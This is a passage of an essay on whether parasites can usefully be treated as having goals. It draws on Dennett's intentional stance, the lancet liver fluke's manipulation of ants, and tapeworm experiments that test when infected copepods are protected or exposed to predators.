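# Treating Parasites as if They Had Goals, and How Well the Predictions Hold

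## What does it mean to say that a parasite wants something?

A parasite lives in or on another organism, its host, and feeds at the host's expense. Many parasites must pass through two or three host species in a fixed order before they can breed, and many change how a host looks or behaves. Biologists often describe these changes in terms of purpose. They say that a worm wants its fish to be eaten, or that a fungus wants its spores carried by the wind, and they use the supposed want to predict what the infected animal will do next. The philosopher Daniel Dennett named this way of predicting the intentional stance, and the abstract of his *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) lists evolutionary theory among the fields that use it, along with cognitive science and artificial intelligence. Nobody supposes that a tapeworm makes plans. The lancet liver fluke, an example that both Dennett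 and ecology textbooks use, is the easiest case for seeing what wanting can mean for a creature that doesn't plan.

### The lancet fluke and its three hosts

The lancet liver fluke, *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*, is a small flatworm that lives as an adult in the gall bladder and bile ducts of sheep, cattle and other grazing mammals. Its eggs leave in the mammal's dung, and land snails swallow them while feeding on it. More than a hundred snail species can serve as hosts, according to the veterinary review *Chronic Wasting Due to Liver and Rumen Flukes in Sheep*. A larva hatches in the snail's gut, bores through the gut wall and settles in the digestive gland, where two further generations develop over three to four months. The second of these produces larvae called cercariae, which move to the snail's breathing passage. The snail expels them in balls of slime, which ants eat.

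*Expression of trematode-induced zombie-ant behavior is strongly associated with temperature* (Gasque and Fredensborg, 2023) describes what happens after cercariae infect an ant. Most settle in the ant's abdomen and turn into resting larvae, or metacercariae. One, occasionally more, goes to the suboesophageal ganglion, a mass of nerve cells in the ant's head. The ant then climbs a plant, locks its jaws on it and stays there. If a grazing mammal swallows the ant along with the plant, the resting larvae break out of their cysts in the mammal's gut, move to the bile ducts, mature and lay eggs. If no mammal comes, the ant unlocks its jaws, walks off and climbs again another day. Temperature largely determines when the ant locks and unlocks its jaws.

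Parasitologists call the snail and the ant intermediate hosts, because the parasite develops in them, and the sheep the final (or definitive) host, because the parasite reproduces sexually there. The parasite passes from ant to sheep by trophic transmission, which means that the next host eats the present one. A parasite cannot survive in its next host until it reaches the infective stage, so a predator that eats the present host earlier kills the parasite too. The parasite also dies if its host is eaten by a dead-end predator, one in which the parasite cannot live, such as a fish for a worm that has to mature in a duck. A parasite may therefore benefit at one time from predation enhancement, which makes its host more likely to be eaten, and at another from predation suppression, which makes that less likely. The lancet fluke cannot survive outside its ant, so anything that kills the ant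 before a grazer arrives, such as a predator or the midday heat, also kills the fluke.

### One ant, three ways of predicting it

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The most basic is the physical stance, which applies the laws of physics to what the thing is made of and what is acting on it. Dennett calls it a dogma of the physical sciences that this strategy always works in principle. It is often impractical.

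Taking the physical stance toward the ant would mean tracing the causes that lead from the larva to the jaw muscles, and researchers have found a few of them. Martín-Vega, Garbout and colleagues (2018), in *3D virtual histology at the host/parasite interface*, scanned infected ants with X-rays and found the larva in direct contact with brain tissue at the very front of the ganglion. In one ant with several larvae in its brain, only the foremost touched the tissue. Li, Goater and Wasmuth (2026), in *Ant brain metabolomics reveals contrasting purine and amine dynamics*, compared the brain chemistry of infected and uninfected ants through four phases of the climbing cycle. While the infected ants were clamped on, their brains held 190% more adenosine than those of uninfected ants under the same conditions. Adenosine damps nerve activity and helps to regulate sleep in insects, so it may plausibly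 be part of the mechanism. But the comparison could not show whether the increase came from the infection or from hours of hunger and immobility. These findings alone are not yet enough to predict that the ant will climb.

Taking the design stance means ignoring a thing's physical details, assuming it has a certain design, and predicting that it will behave as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Dennett applies the same reasoning to kidneys, hearts and stamens, which were designed by natural selection rather than by a person. On this view the larva's function is to get the ant onto vegetation, so we should expect to find infected ants there. The method works only for designed behaviour. Dennett's example of its limit is an alarm clock filled with liquid helium, whose behaviour we would have to predict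 from physics.

The third strategy is the intentional stance, for which Dennett gives a recipe. Applied to the fluke, it runs as follows.

1. Treat the fluke as a rational agent. Dennett starts from perfect rationality and revises downward as circumstances dictate.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. Dennett's working rule is to attribute all the truths that bear on the agent's interests and that its experience has made available. The fluke, then, believes that it is inside an ant, and that sheep eat grass and whatever is sitting on it.
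3. Work out what it ought to desire. The basic desires, such as survival and procreation, come first, and the means to them follow. A fluke can breed only in a grazing mammal, so it wants to get into one, and so it wants a mammal to swallow the ant.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. It will get the ant up onto the grass and keep it there.

The answer is correct, and reaching it required no chemistry. But the second step does not fit a fluke very well, because Dennett's rule ties beliefs to experience: a man who watched someone load a gun knows that the gun is loaded. A larva in an ant has no experience of grazing sheep. Grazing could have shaped it only through the fate of earlier larvae, some of which ended up in sheep while most did not. Saying what a fluke "believes" is therefore shorthand for saying what selection has fitted it to, so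 the intentional stance relies heavily on the design stance when applied to a fluke.

Dennett applies the strategy to clams, thermostats, apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and even lightning, though he doesn't consider them all equal as believers. A thermostat might have half a dozen beliefs about the room and the boiler, but the same device, connected differently, could control the water level in a tank, so very little in it is specifically about heat. Richer beliefs need more ways of finding out about the world and more ways of acting on it. By that measure, a fluke larva is surely closer to a thermostat than to a sheep.

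Dennett also describes a case in which the strategy is worthless. One can treat a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, and so predict that it will not move. But everyone already knew that, and chose the beliefs and desires to fit, so the exercise adds no predictive power. The same objection applies to the climbing ant, since people had watched ants climb before they explained the climbing by what the fluke wants. To add predictive power, the attributed goal has to lead observers to something they did not already know. Whether agent talk in biology ever does this is disputed. He holds that anyone is free to adopt the stance, but that whether it then succeeds is a matter of objective fact.

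### Reasons that nobody has had

Dennett's *Breaking the Spell* (2006) opens with an ant that climbs a blade of grass, falls, and climbs again. Dennett asks what benefit the ant is seeking and answers that this is the wrong question, because the ant gains nothing. The climb serves the reproductive prospects of a fluke that has infected it. His essay *The Evolution of Culture* reaches the same conclusion about the ant by asking the lawyers' question *cui bono?* (who benefits?). The book is about religion, and Dennett compares the fluke to ideas that people serve to their own detriment, but his account of the fluke does not depend on the comparison. The fluke, he writes, has no brain and is "no more intelligent than a carrot". (Flukes do have a little nerve tissue at the head end, but that is little reason to think they can plan.) It just happens to have features that affect ant brains in a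 way that benefits it, much as some butterflies have wing spots that scare off birds without understanding what the spots do.

Dennett calls the reason behind an evolved design a free-floating rationale. Evolution arrives blindly at designs that work, and anyone who studies one afterwards can state why it works, as if a designer had reasoned it out, although nobody did. His main example is fruit. Heavy, sugary fruit takes a lot of a plant's resources to make, but an animal that eats it gets energy, carries the seeds away and drops them in dung, which fertilizes them. The exchange benefits both, though for some fifty million years neither plant nor animal understood it. Termites are another example, and a favourite of Dennett's according to Tufts Now's *why are there minds* (2017). Australian cathedral termites build mounds that regulate temperature and gases, although no termite designs them.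 Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension".

Suppose that fluke larvae once varied in how they affected ants, and that some variants got more ants eaten by grazing mammals than others did. Those variants left more descendants, which inherited the effect. "The fluke wants a sheep to eat the ant" then means that larvae of this lineage affect ants as they do because, in the past, those effects got ants eaten by sheep and similar animals. This is a goal attribution, a statement that behaviour is aimed at some outcome, and its truth does not depend on whether anything inside the fluke represents a sheep.

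On this reading, the statement is about past selection, so a present benefit is not enough to establish it. A parasite might benefit from an effect that selection never favoured. The rationale for a trait can also go out of date. Dennett's example is the human sweet tooth, which helped hunter-gatherers when food energy was scarce but does harm where sugar is plentiful. Similarly, flukes would presumably keep sending ants up the grass in a meadow where no livestock or deer remained to eat them.

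Reading "wants" as shorthand for what selection has favoured also helps explain the behaviour of the fluke larva in the ant's head. This larva causes the ant to climb but will never breed. It loses the ability to infect the final host, and the larvae in the abdomen benefit instead, as Kuziel (2010) explains in *Parasitic Behaviors of the Lancet Liver Fluke*, a student review. Selection can favour a sacrifice that helps enough close relatives to reproduce, so the larva's role is less puzzling than it would be if wanting had to be a state of the individual larva. Gasque and Fredensborg accordingly call its move to the head an act of altruistic kin selection. Kuziel cautions that larvae from one slime ball may not all be closely related, in which case the explanation would need more work.

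Kuziel also gives a simple model of how much manipulation selection should favour. Let *p* be the chance that the larvae reach a mammal if they do nothing to the ant, and let *m*(*E*) be the chance if they put effort *E* into manipulating it. The benefit is *m*(*E*) − *p*, which grows with effort but ever more slowly. The cost, *c*(*E*), grows too: it covers the lost reproduction of the larva in the head and the added risk that the ant dies on its exposed perch. Selection should favour the effort at which

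*m*(*E*) − *p* − *c*(*E*)

is greatest, and in general that falls short of the effort that would make *m*(*E*) as large as possible. So even a correct statement that the fluke wants the ant eaten does not imply that the fluke will do everything that could bring this about.

### The ant's behaviour as the fluke's trait

One difficulty is that the ant does the climbing. The usual view is that an animal's genes shape its own body and behaviour, which together make up its phenotype. Dawkins (1982), in *The Extended Phenotype*, argued that a gene's effects can extend beyond the body of the animal that carries it, and titled one chapter "Host Phenotypes of Parasite Genes". Valentino and Greenspan (2019), in *Extended phenotype in evolutionary medicine*, define a gene's extended phenotype as those of its effects that appear in an organism whose cells do not contain the gene. By this definition,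 the ant's grip on the grass is as much a trait of the fluke as the shape of the fluke's own sucker, and selection among flukes can alter it. In a review of a later collection on host manipulation, Cloutier (2013) reports Dawkins's description of a host phenotype bent in a direction hostile to the host's own genes.

This justifies talking about the fluke's goal when only an ant is moving, but it doesn't show that the fluke has one. Under Valentino and Greenspan's definition, a gene's effects on another organism only sometimes raise the fitness of the gene's carrier. A parasite that makes its host ill affects the host's behaviour whether or not the parasite benefits.

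### Three explanations for a host that behaves oddly

*Non-Specific Manipulation of Gammarid Behaviour by P. minutus Parasite Enhances Their Predation* (Jacquin, Mori and colleagues, 2014) sets out three rival explanations for such changes. The first is host manipulation, in which the parasite causes the change and selection favoured the change because it raises the parasite's chance of survival or transmission. The second is that the change is a side effect of infection with no adaptive value. The third is that the host is compensating for the damage. If a worm takes some of a fish's food, the hungry fish might feed for longer and in more open water, and herons would catch more infected fish as a result.

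In all three cases, an observer could see a heron catch an infected fish and the worm move on to the next stage of its life. The worm wanted this, in the sense given above, only if it manipulated the fish. If the change in the fish is a by-product, no goal lies behind it, and if the fish is compensating, the goal is the fish's. Thomas, Moore and colleagues (2007), in *Parasites that Manipulate Their Hosts*, recall that researchers at first tended to accept every change in an infected host as good for the parasite, without testing the alternatives, until two critical papers called for more rigour. The alternatives can be hard to separate. Lethargy in a person with sleeping sickness might help the parasite, the patient or both, and it looks much like the lethargy that accompanies other infections. Thomas and colleagues add that a parasite may have inherited its effect on hosts from an ancestor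 that benefited from it, and may gain nothing from it today.

The lancet fluke is a strong candidate for manipulation. Uninfected ants do not go through the daily cycle of clamping on and letting go, and a single larva in the right part of the head is enough to produce it. That larva gives up its own reproduction, which is hard to explain if the climbing doesn't benefit its relatives. But the behaviour could also be a by-product of infection. Li and colleagues suggest that a large, active larva pressing on the ganglion could raise adenosine through tissue damage, stress and the ant's immune response, and they note that a clamped ant closely resembles the many wasps and bees that sleep on flowers overnight. Selection may have then strengthened such a side effect. Evidence that sheep are more likely to swallow clamped ants than free ones would settle the question, but researchers claim this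 more cautiously than textbooks do. Thomas and colleagues write that the behaviour "is thought to" enhance transmission, and nearly twenty years later Li and colleagues still write that attached ants "are presumed" to be eaten at a higher rate.

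## How does an attributed goal become a prediction that can fail?

If biologists choose a parasite's goal to fit what they already know, such as that infected ants climb, those facts cannot test it. To test the goal, they have to use it to predict something that nobody has observed yet and that might turn out to be false. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, describes how evolutionary biologists do this, and argues that their use of agents and goals needs no other justification. The article reviews *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), by the philosopher Samir Okasha. Gardner complains that Okasha asks how well the concept of an agent describes organisms, when scientists care more about whether it helps them form testable hypotheses. He compares it to the way biologists who study cycles in rabbit numbers often treat the size of the population as a complex number.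 A real population can't have such a size, but the mathematics works, and Gardner thinks treating a rabbit as an agent is useful in the same way, even though it is false.

### From a goal to an optimum

In the optimality approach, a biologist names an agent and its goal, works out which version of a trait would best achieve that goal, and compares the answer with real organisms. Gardner thinks the approach needs an agent because a trait has an optimum only relative to some goal. Identifying the optimum doesn't imply that the organism has reached it, and Gardner holds that no trait ever quite reaches its optimum.

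Kuziel's model of the lancet fluke shows how this can work. The effort *E* that is best for the fluke is the one at which

*m*′(*E*) = *c*′(*E*),

where the marks stand for rates of change. In words, a little more effort would then add exactly as much to the cost as to the chance of reaching a mammal. Now imagine two regions, in one of which ants on exposed perches die more often. There the cost rises more steeply with effort, so the two rates become equal at a lower effort, and the model predicts that flukes from the harsher region manipulate their ants less. That prediction could fail. Nor does it require either population of flukes to be at its optimum, only that selection has pushed each of them towards its own.

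Because Gardner accepts that traits can be imperfect, a single failed prediction is easy to excuse. If the flukes in one meadow kept their ants up longer than the model predicted, a defender of the model could blame incomplete adaptation or an unmeasured disadvantage. A failed prediction about the difference between two populations, or between two ages of the same parasite, is harder to excuse, because many such imperfections would affect both sides of the comparison. Gardner notes that biologists often pair the optimality approach with such comparisons.

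Predictions depend as much on the choice of agent as on the choice of goal. If each fluke larva in an ant pursued only its own reproduction, none should move to the ant's head, because the larva that does so never breeds. The prediction changes if the larva's goal is inclusive fitness, which also counts its effects on its relatives' reproduction. Gardner argues that evolutionary theory settles such choices, so biologists need not make them case by case. On this view, the individual organism is the agent, and its goal is inclusive fitness wherever relatives affect one another. A group can also be an agent, but only where selection within it is absent or negligible, as in a clone. If all the larvae in an ant were one clone, treating either the single larva or the whole batch as the agent would give the same predictions, and Gardner would accept both. If the larvae came from several eggs, the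 predictions could differ.

### Unity of purpose

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, separates three settings in which biologists attribute goals. In the mid-twentieth century, biologists and philosophers attributed them to any process that reliably reaches an endpoint despite disturbance, such as the control of body temperature or the growth of a tadpole into a frog. Okasha doubts that these processes have much in common, and points out that a process's behaviour usually fits many possible goals. Researchers who study animal minds call behaviour goal-directed only if it comes from a mental representation of the goal. In one of their tests, they teach a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food unattractive, and if the rat keeps pressing, it is acting from habit.

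Evolutionary biologists use goals in a third way, treating the function of a behaviour as if it were the organism's goal. For example, they might say that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they "want" the queen's offspring to be reared instead. This is a claim about why selection favoured egg-eating. The bee doesn't really want anything, and its nervous system is too simple for a psychological explanation. Statements about what a fluke wants are also evolutionary, so they don't specify what the behaviour responds to at the time, which can differ from the attributed goal. Okasha discusses plankton that follow the light but probably benefit from something that varies with it, such as safety from predators.

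Even if "wants" only means "has the function of", Okasha sees a reason to talk about goals as well as functions, which is that functions belong to individual traits while goals belong to whole organisms. Saying that an organism has a goal assumes that its traits evolved because they all contribute to its fitness, which Okasha calls unity of purpose. This requires the genes behind those traits to have the same evolutionary interests, so that what spreads one spreads the others. Most organisms come close, because they have evolved ways of suppressing conflict among their genes, but there are exceptions. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome that destroys all sperm bearing a Y. This leaves the fly with far fewer viable sperm, but the chromosome spreads. Someone who assumed that all the fly's traits served its reproduction would not understand its sperm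 production.

An ant infected with lancet fluke is another of Okasha's exceptions. Its foraging serves its own survival and reproduction, but its evening climb works against them, as if the ant had two incompatible goals. An observer who treated the ant as a single agent would keep expecting it to go back to the nest. Attributing the climb to the fluke solves this problem, but it assumes that the fluke larvae are unified enough to be treated as one agent, which again depends on how closely related they are.

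It is less clear how much unity is enough. Wilson, in a review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, objects that people are often at odds with themselves and are still agents, and that unity in organisms also comes in degrees. In some plants, genes in the mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing bodies, make the plant male-sterile and spread as a result. Okasha attributes the sterility to those genes. Wilson replies that one could as easily say that the plant tolerates it. This seems right about the wording, but an observer can't predict anything from saying that a plant "tolerates" whatever happens to it. Okasha's condition is most useful as a warning that predictions based on one agent's goal will be poor wherever another agent's interests affect the outcome, as we would expect with parasites.

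### Is agent talk a trap?

In his book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2009) calls agent talk "something of a trap". He grants that it can suggest good ideas, but he worries that people find it hard to stop talking this way once they start, because it draws on the mental tools they use to deal with one another. They then want a grand rationale for everything rather than a list of causes. He calls this habit "Darwinian paranoia", a term he takes from the biologist Richard Francis.

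Dennett answered in *Homunculi Rule*, one of three reviews of the book printed together in Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Godfrey-Smith had described agent talk as an uneasy mixture of the metaphorical and the literal. Dennett agrees, but calls this "a feature, not a bug", because he thinks no sharp line separates real agents from things that merely resemble them. He also points out that Godfrey-Smith uses such language himself, as when he describes one member of a group preventing the others from reproducing. Dennett says he looked in the book for cases where thinking about agents had misled biologists, and found none.

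*Agential thinking* (Veit, 2021) names two dangers of agent talk: it discourages some hypotheses, and it revives essentialism, here the habit of looking for one lasting entity, such as the selfish gene, as the true beneficiary of evolution. The main example of the first danger comes from experiments on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Mutant cells that produce glue form a mat at the surface of the broth, where there is more oxygen. Other mutants then appear that live in the mat without making glue, and as they multiply the mat collapses. Biologists called these cells cheats, which makes them sound like a problem to be solved. Rainey and Kerr proposed in 2010 that they could instead act as seeds, since they can leave a doomed mat. Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested the idea in 2014, starting from 140 beakers, and found that groups whose life cycle included cheats reached a higher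 fitness than groups from which they purged cheats.

Veit suggests that the word "cheat" had made this possibility hard to see, and cites the biologist Corina Tarnita, who recommends "producers" and "non-producers" instead. The example does show that the label was misleading. It is weaker evidence that the label held anyone back, because Rainey and Kerr used the word in the title of the paper that proposed the new role. The mistake was in the choice of goal. "Cheat" implied that the cells worked against the group, which nobody had tested.

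DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) go further in *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*), denying that agency is an empirically meaningful property. Their main target is the view that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, says that they have "tilted at a broad target", but agrees that such bold claims would need strong proof. DiFrisco and Gawne accept goals in the sense of outcomes that past selection favoured, though they prefer to call them adaptations.

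One of DiFrisco and Gawne's arguments nevertheless applies to any goal attribution. Animals reliably die, from many starting points and by many routes, but death is not their goal. If the only evidence for a goal is what the system ends up doing, the goal cannot explain what it does. They therefore ask for some detectable feature, other than the outcome, that determines what the goal is. Parasites with several hosts meet this requirement unusually well. By infecting different animals, researchers can find out where a worm grows, how old it must be to survive the move to its next host, and in which species it can breed, all without watching how an infected host behaves. They can therefore use the life cycle to identify the goal, then test predictions from that goal against the host's behaviour.

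### What counts as a successful prediction

A goal attribution has predicted something about a parasite if three conditions hold:

- Researchers derived the prediction before they had the data, preferably from the parasite's life cycle.
- The explanation that the change is a by-product of infection predicts something else.
- The researchers measured the direction of the change or its size, and did not merely show that infected and uninfected hosts differ.

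The most familiar prediction in the field is that predators will eat more infected hosts than uninfected ones. It follows directly from the claim that a worm wants its host eaten. *Manipulation of host behaviour by parasites* (Poulin, 2000) analysed fourteen published estimates of how much more often the final host caught infected intermediate hosts than uninfected ones, and all fourteen were statistically significant increases. But a worm that merely left its host weak, slow or hungry would have the same effect. Although the prediction came true, it fails the second condition because it doesn't distinguish a parasite with a goal from one that only does damage.

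Large effects on behaviour are no better as evidence of a goal. An earlier analysis by Poulin, from 1994, found that the parasites that changed host behaviour most were those that did not appear to benefit from the change. In the data for both analyses, Poulin measured each effect as the difference between the means for infected and uninfected hosts, divided by their pooled standard deviation (Cohen's *d*, apart from a small correction for sample size). He then dropped the sign, because he was interested in how much hosts changed, not in which direction. A parasite that made its host twice as bold could therefore get a similar score to one that made its host twice as timid, although the goal might predict only one of these changes.

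Even predictions made in advance and in good faith will look more accurate than they are if failures stay unpublished. Among 107 comparisons involving parasites that pass to the next host by being eaten, Poulin found that reported effects on behaviour shrank over time (a rank correlation of −0.385 between effect size and year of publication). He found no significant trend among 30 comparisons involving parasites with no obvious benefit from changing their hosts. One possible reason for the decline is that early researchers studied thorny-headed worms, which are unusually strong manipulators. Another, which Poulin finds more troubling, is that researchers and journals at first preferred results that agreed with a fashionable hypothesis.

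A better test needs an observation that we would not expect from illness. Illness does not explain why a host would become harder to catch until its parasite is infective and easier to catch afterwards. Without a further assumption, it also does not explain why a host would become more exposed to predators in which the parasite can live than to predators in which it would die.

### Poulin's criteria for an adaptation

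Whether a goal predicts well and whether the change in the host is an adaptation are related questions, but not the same one. Poulin (1995), in *Adaptive changes in the behaviour of parasitized animals*, proposed four criteria for calling such a change adaptive:

1. The change is complex.
2. It shows signs of purposive design, meaning that it fits its presumed function closely.
3. It has arisen independently in several lineages of hosts or parasites. This makes adaptation more likely but is not required.
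4. Researchers have shown that it raises the fitness of the host or the parasite.

Few of the examples in Poulin's survey met more than two of these criteria. Some changes were spectacular, but most were simple increases or decreases in something the host already did. For most, nobody had demonstrated a gain in fitness. The evidence for the lancet fluke is strong on complexity and design but weaker on fitness, because researchers still only presume that climbing makes ants more likely to be eaten.

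The criterion of purposive design is supposed to exclude by-products from which a parasite happens to profit, but it depends on an observer's judgement of purpose, and people see purpose easily. In a 1944 experiment that Veit describes, Heider and Simmel showed adults a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and the viewers attributed intentions to the shapes. Predictions made in advance are a less subjective way to judge design. If a parasite's life cycle implies that the host should change at a certain age and towards a certain predator, and the host does so, the judgement that the change fits its function no longer rests on an impression.

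### Does the intentional stance add anything?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that the work belongs to the design stance. Selection has shaped the fluke to reach a mammal, and biologists can use optimality reasoning to work out what a well-shaped fluke would do. Kuziel's formula contains chances, costs and effort, but no wants. Gardner concedes that biologists sometimes derive their results without any notion of agency and translate them into agent language afterwards. According to Veit, agent talk works where biologists have already identified the right unit of selection and the pressures on it, and it is then unclear what the talk adds beyond a neat summary. von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, makes a related point about Dennett's habit of treating natural selection itself as an agent, "Mother Nature". Her supposed beliefs explain nothing, since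 she simply does what she "desires". The fluke's belief that sheep eat grass seems just as unnecessary, because the fact that sheep eat grass is enough to give the same prediction.

The case on the other side is mostly about how people come up with predictions. Gardner observes that people readily solve problems about agents with goals that defeat them in abstract form, so a biologist who asks what a worm would want may notice a possibility that equations for gene frequencies would hide. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, add that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and take less computation than step-by-step ones, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works. Okasha makes a stronger claim. If an organism's traits really do serve one end, then the goal describes a pattern that a list of separate functions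 would miss. Someone told only that the larva's function is to get the ant up the grass has no reason to expect the ant ever to come down. Someone told that the fluke wants to reach a sheep alive can work out that the ant should leave its perch before the midday heat kills it. (Observers knew about the descent already, so this illustrates the reasoning and is not a successful prediction.)

A careful user of the design stance could reach the same conclusion by describing the function more broadly, as delivering live larvae to a grazing mammal. For a fluke, the intentional stance therefore seems to be a quick and sometimes productive way of doing design-stance reasoning, and its predictions have to be judged by the same standard. Attributing beliefs would add something only if a parasite acted differently depending on what it had been able to detect, such as its host's age or the presence of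 a competitor, and if its goal and actual surroundings were not enough to predict those differences.

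## Does the goal predict when the host is put at risk?

A worm that has to pass from a small crustacean to a fish dies if the fish eats the crustacean too soon. If we treat the worm as having the goal of reaching a fish, we should expect its host to be harder to catch than an uninfected animal at first, and easier once the worm can survive in a fish. Researchers can find out when the change should come by feeding worms of different ages to fish and seeing which survive.

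Most of the experiments use the tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus*. It grows first in a copepod, a tiny freshwater crustacean, then in a fish, the three-spined stickleback, and breeds in the gut of a bird that eats the fish. Researchers can breed the worm in the laboratory, give copepods one larva at a time, and later look for the worm through the transparent body of a living male copepod.

### Why protection should evolve more easily than exposure

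Parker, Ball and colleagues (2009) modelled the timing in *When should a trophically transmitted parasite manipulate its host?* A few death rates are enough to show the main idea. Suppose that suitable predators eat hosts at a rate *λ*, and that everything else, including dead-end predators and disease, kills them at a rate *μ*. If the worm becomes infective at age *T*, its chance of reaching the next host is

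exp[−(*λ*₀ + *μ*₀)*T*] × *λ*₁ / (*λ*₁ + *μ*₁),

where 0 marks the rates before that age and 1 the rates after it. The exponential is the chance that the host lives long enough. Lowering either death rate raises it, so a worm can gain just by making its host keep still, whichever predators are about. The fraction is the chance that a suitable predator reaches the host before anything else kills it. If the worm makes its host equally reckless towards all dangers, *λ*₁ and *μ*₁ rise together and the fraction stays the same.

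If a worm needs ten days to become infective and its host faces a 5% daily risk from each of two sources, the worm has about a 37% chance of surviving that long. Halving both risks during those ten days raises the chance to about 61%, while doubling both once the worm is infective adds nothing. This fits the claim that unspecific predation suppression may evolve more easily than predation enhancement, which Cézilly, Perrot-Minnot and Rigaud take from Parker and colleagues in their 2014 review, *Cooperation and conflict in host manipulation*.

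This reasoning assumes that hosts die at a steady rate. If most hosts instead live for a fixed time and die with the worm still inside them, even clumsy enhancement can benefit the worm, because waiting would also kill it. *Conflicts over host manipulation between different parasites and pathogens* (Hafer 2016) reports that models predict enhancement that has drawbacks for the parasite will evolve mainly where few parasites would otherwise be transmitted and many would die. Suppression also has a limit, since a host that hides all day eats less, and the worm needs food to grow.

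The theory therefore predicts the order of events more firmly than how much the worm will expose its host to risk. A worm that protected its host at first and then simply let it return to normal would still fit the theory.

### Hosts with a single parasite

Wedekind and Milinski (1996) found that infective tapeworms made copepods more active and that sticklebacks caught more of the infected copepods. Sticklebacks also caught active copepods, with or without a worm, more often, so later researchers have used activity as a measure of risk. The link is not certain, because Urdal, Tierney and Jakobsen (1995) had reported that the same tapeworm changed the activity of copepods but not their susceptibility to predators.

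Hammerschmidt, Koch and colleagues (2009), in *When to Go*, asked at what age the tapeworm ought to move. Waiting improves its chance of establishing itself in a fish, but the copepod may die in the meantime. If *G*(*t*) is the chance that a worm of age *t* establishes itself, and *m* is the copepod's death rate, then in the simplest case the best age is the one at which

*G*′(*t*) / *G*(*t*) = *m*.

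The worm should stay in the copepod as long as another day there improves its prospects in the fish by a larger proportion than the day's risk of dying. Hammerschmidt and colleagues combined a model with experiments and found that there was a best age for moving to the fish. Worms that moved at around that age did best in the stickleback, reproduced most in the final host and had the fittest offspring. Infected copepods also switched from suppression to enhancement at around that age. This is strong evidence for the goal, because the best age depends on how the worms fare later and not on how the copepods behave.

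Weinreich, Benesh and Milinski (2013) tested the protective phase by measuring predation directly. Copepods were less likely to be eaten if they carried a tapeworm that was not yet infective or young *Camallanus lacustris*, a roundworm that also passes from copepods to fish.

Dianne, Perrot-Minnot and colleagues (2011) found the same order of events in thorny-headed worms, or acanthocephalans, which develop in shrimp-like crustaceans called gammarids. Immature worms made gammarids less vulnerable to predators, while worms able to infect their next host made them more vulnerable.

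It is less clear why infective worms make gammarids easier to catch. The orange colour of *Pomphorhynchus laevis* shows through the gammarid's skin, and the infected gammarid loses its usual aversion to light. Cézilly and colleagues describe an early study that attributed the extra deaths to both changes, and later experiments, one of them with painted gammarids, that found neither was responsible. Infected gammarids might simply be less vigorous, which would make their exposure a by-product of infection. However, weakness would not explain why they were safer than usual a few weeks earlier.

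Malaria parasites show a similar reversal in mosquitoes, for which feeding on blood is risky. Parasites at the stage that cannot yet infect a new host affect mosquito feeding in the opposite way from those at the stage that can. Yet for one malaria species, researchers reproduced the stage-specific changes in uninfected mosquitoes by provoking their immune systems. A well-timed reversal is therefore good evidence against ordinary illness as the explanation, but it might still come from a host response that happens to follow the same timetable.

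Activity can also change for reasons other than infection. Hafer-Hahmann (2019), in *Behavior out of control*, measured the activity of 1,517 copepods about one and two weeks after the date of infection. Uninfected copepods also became more active, perhaps because they got used to the test, but infected ones changed more. A rise in activity is therefore evidence of a switch only if it is larger than the rise in uninfected copepods over the same days.

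Hafer-Hahmann also bred for three generations from the copepods that changed most and from those that changed least. The two lines differed mainly in their general activity and hardly at all in how they responded to the worm. In a companion experiment that selected the worms instead, the strength of manipulation did change within a few generations. This supports treating the change in the copepod as a trait of the worm, as Dawkins proposed, because worms evidently inherit differences in it. But an earlier comparison of wild populations only partly supports this view. The strength of enhancement depended only on where the worms came from, as one would expect, but the strength of suppression depended only on where the copepods came from.

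### Two worms of different ages

A sharper test is to put two worms with opposed interests into one copepod. The older worm is infective and would benefit if a fish ate the copepod now, but the younger one would die. Hafer and Milinski (2015), in *When parasites disagree*, ran this test with laboratory-bred copepods that had never been exposed to a parasite. They exposed each copepod to zero, one or two tapeworm larvae on day 0, and again on day 7, so that some copepods carried worms a week apart in age. Larvae that shared a copepod always came from different families.

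Hafer and Milinski dropped the plate holding the copepods by 3 mm to imitate a fish that strikes and misses. After such an attack a copepod should keep still, because the fish is probably still near. They filmed the copepods for 15 minutes and scored two one-minute periods, one starting ten seconds after the drop and the other at the end, recording whether each copepod moved in each two-second interval. The person scoring the films did not know which copepods had which worms. Hafer and Milinski repeated the test every other day from day 9, for about two weeks. They started with 1,992 copepods but analysed only those found to be carrying every larva given to them, which left 147 in the first experiment and 111 in the second.

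Copepods infected with a single worm on day 0 became more active between days 9 and 13, as the worm became infective. Those infected with a single worm on day 7 became less active between days 9 and 11, then more active between days 15 and 19. The rise came about a week later in the experiment, but the worms were roughly the same age. The activity of uninfected copepods did not change significantly.

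The evidence for exposure was weaker than the evidence for protection. Copepods with one worm were clearly less active than uninfected ones while the worm was too young to move to the next host. Once the worms were at least ten days old, there was no significant difference. In single infections, then, Hafer and Milinski saw protection end, but they did not see copepods become more active than uninfected controls. They point out that Hammerschmidt and colleagues had found enhancement mostly in how soon copepods started moving again after an attack, and much less in the activity measured here. Still, a prediction that an infective worm would make its copepod bolder than normal would have been wrong on this measure.

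Between days 13 and 17, a younger worm (from day 7) on its own strongly reduced its copepod's activity, while an older worm (from day 0) on its own had no measurable effect compared with no worm. Copepods with one worm of each age were as active as those with only the older worm and more active than those with only the younger, so the younger worm's effect had disappeared. If both worms had kept up their separate effects, activity should have fallen somewhere in between.

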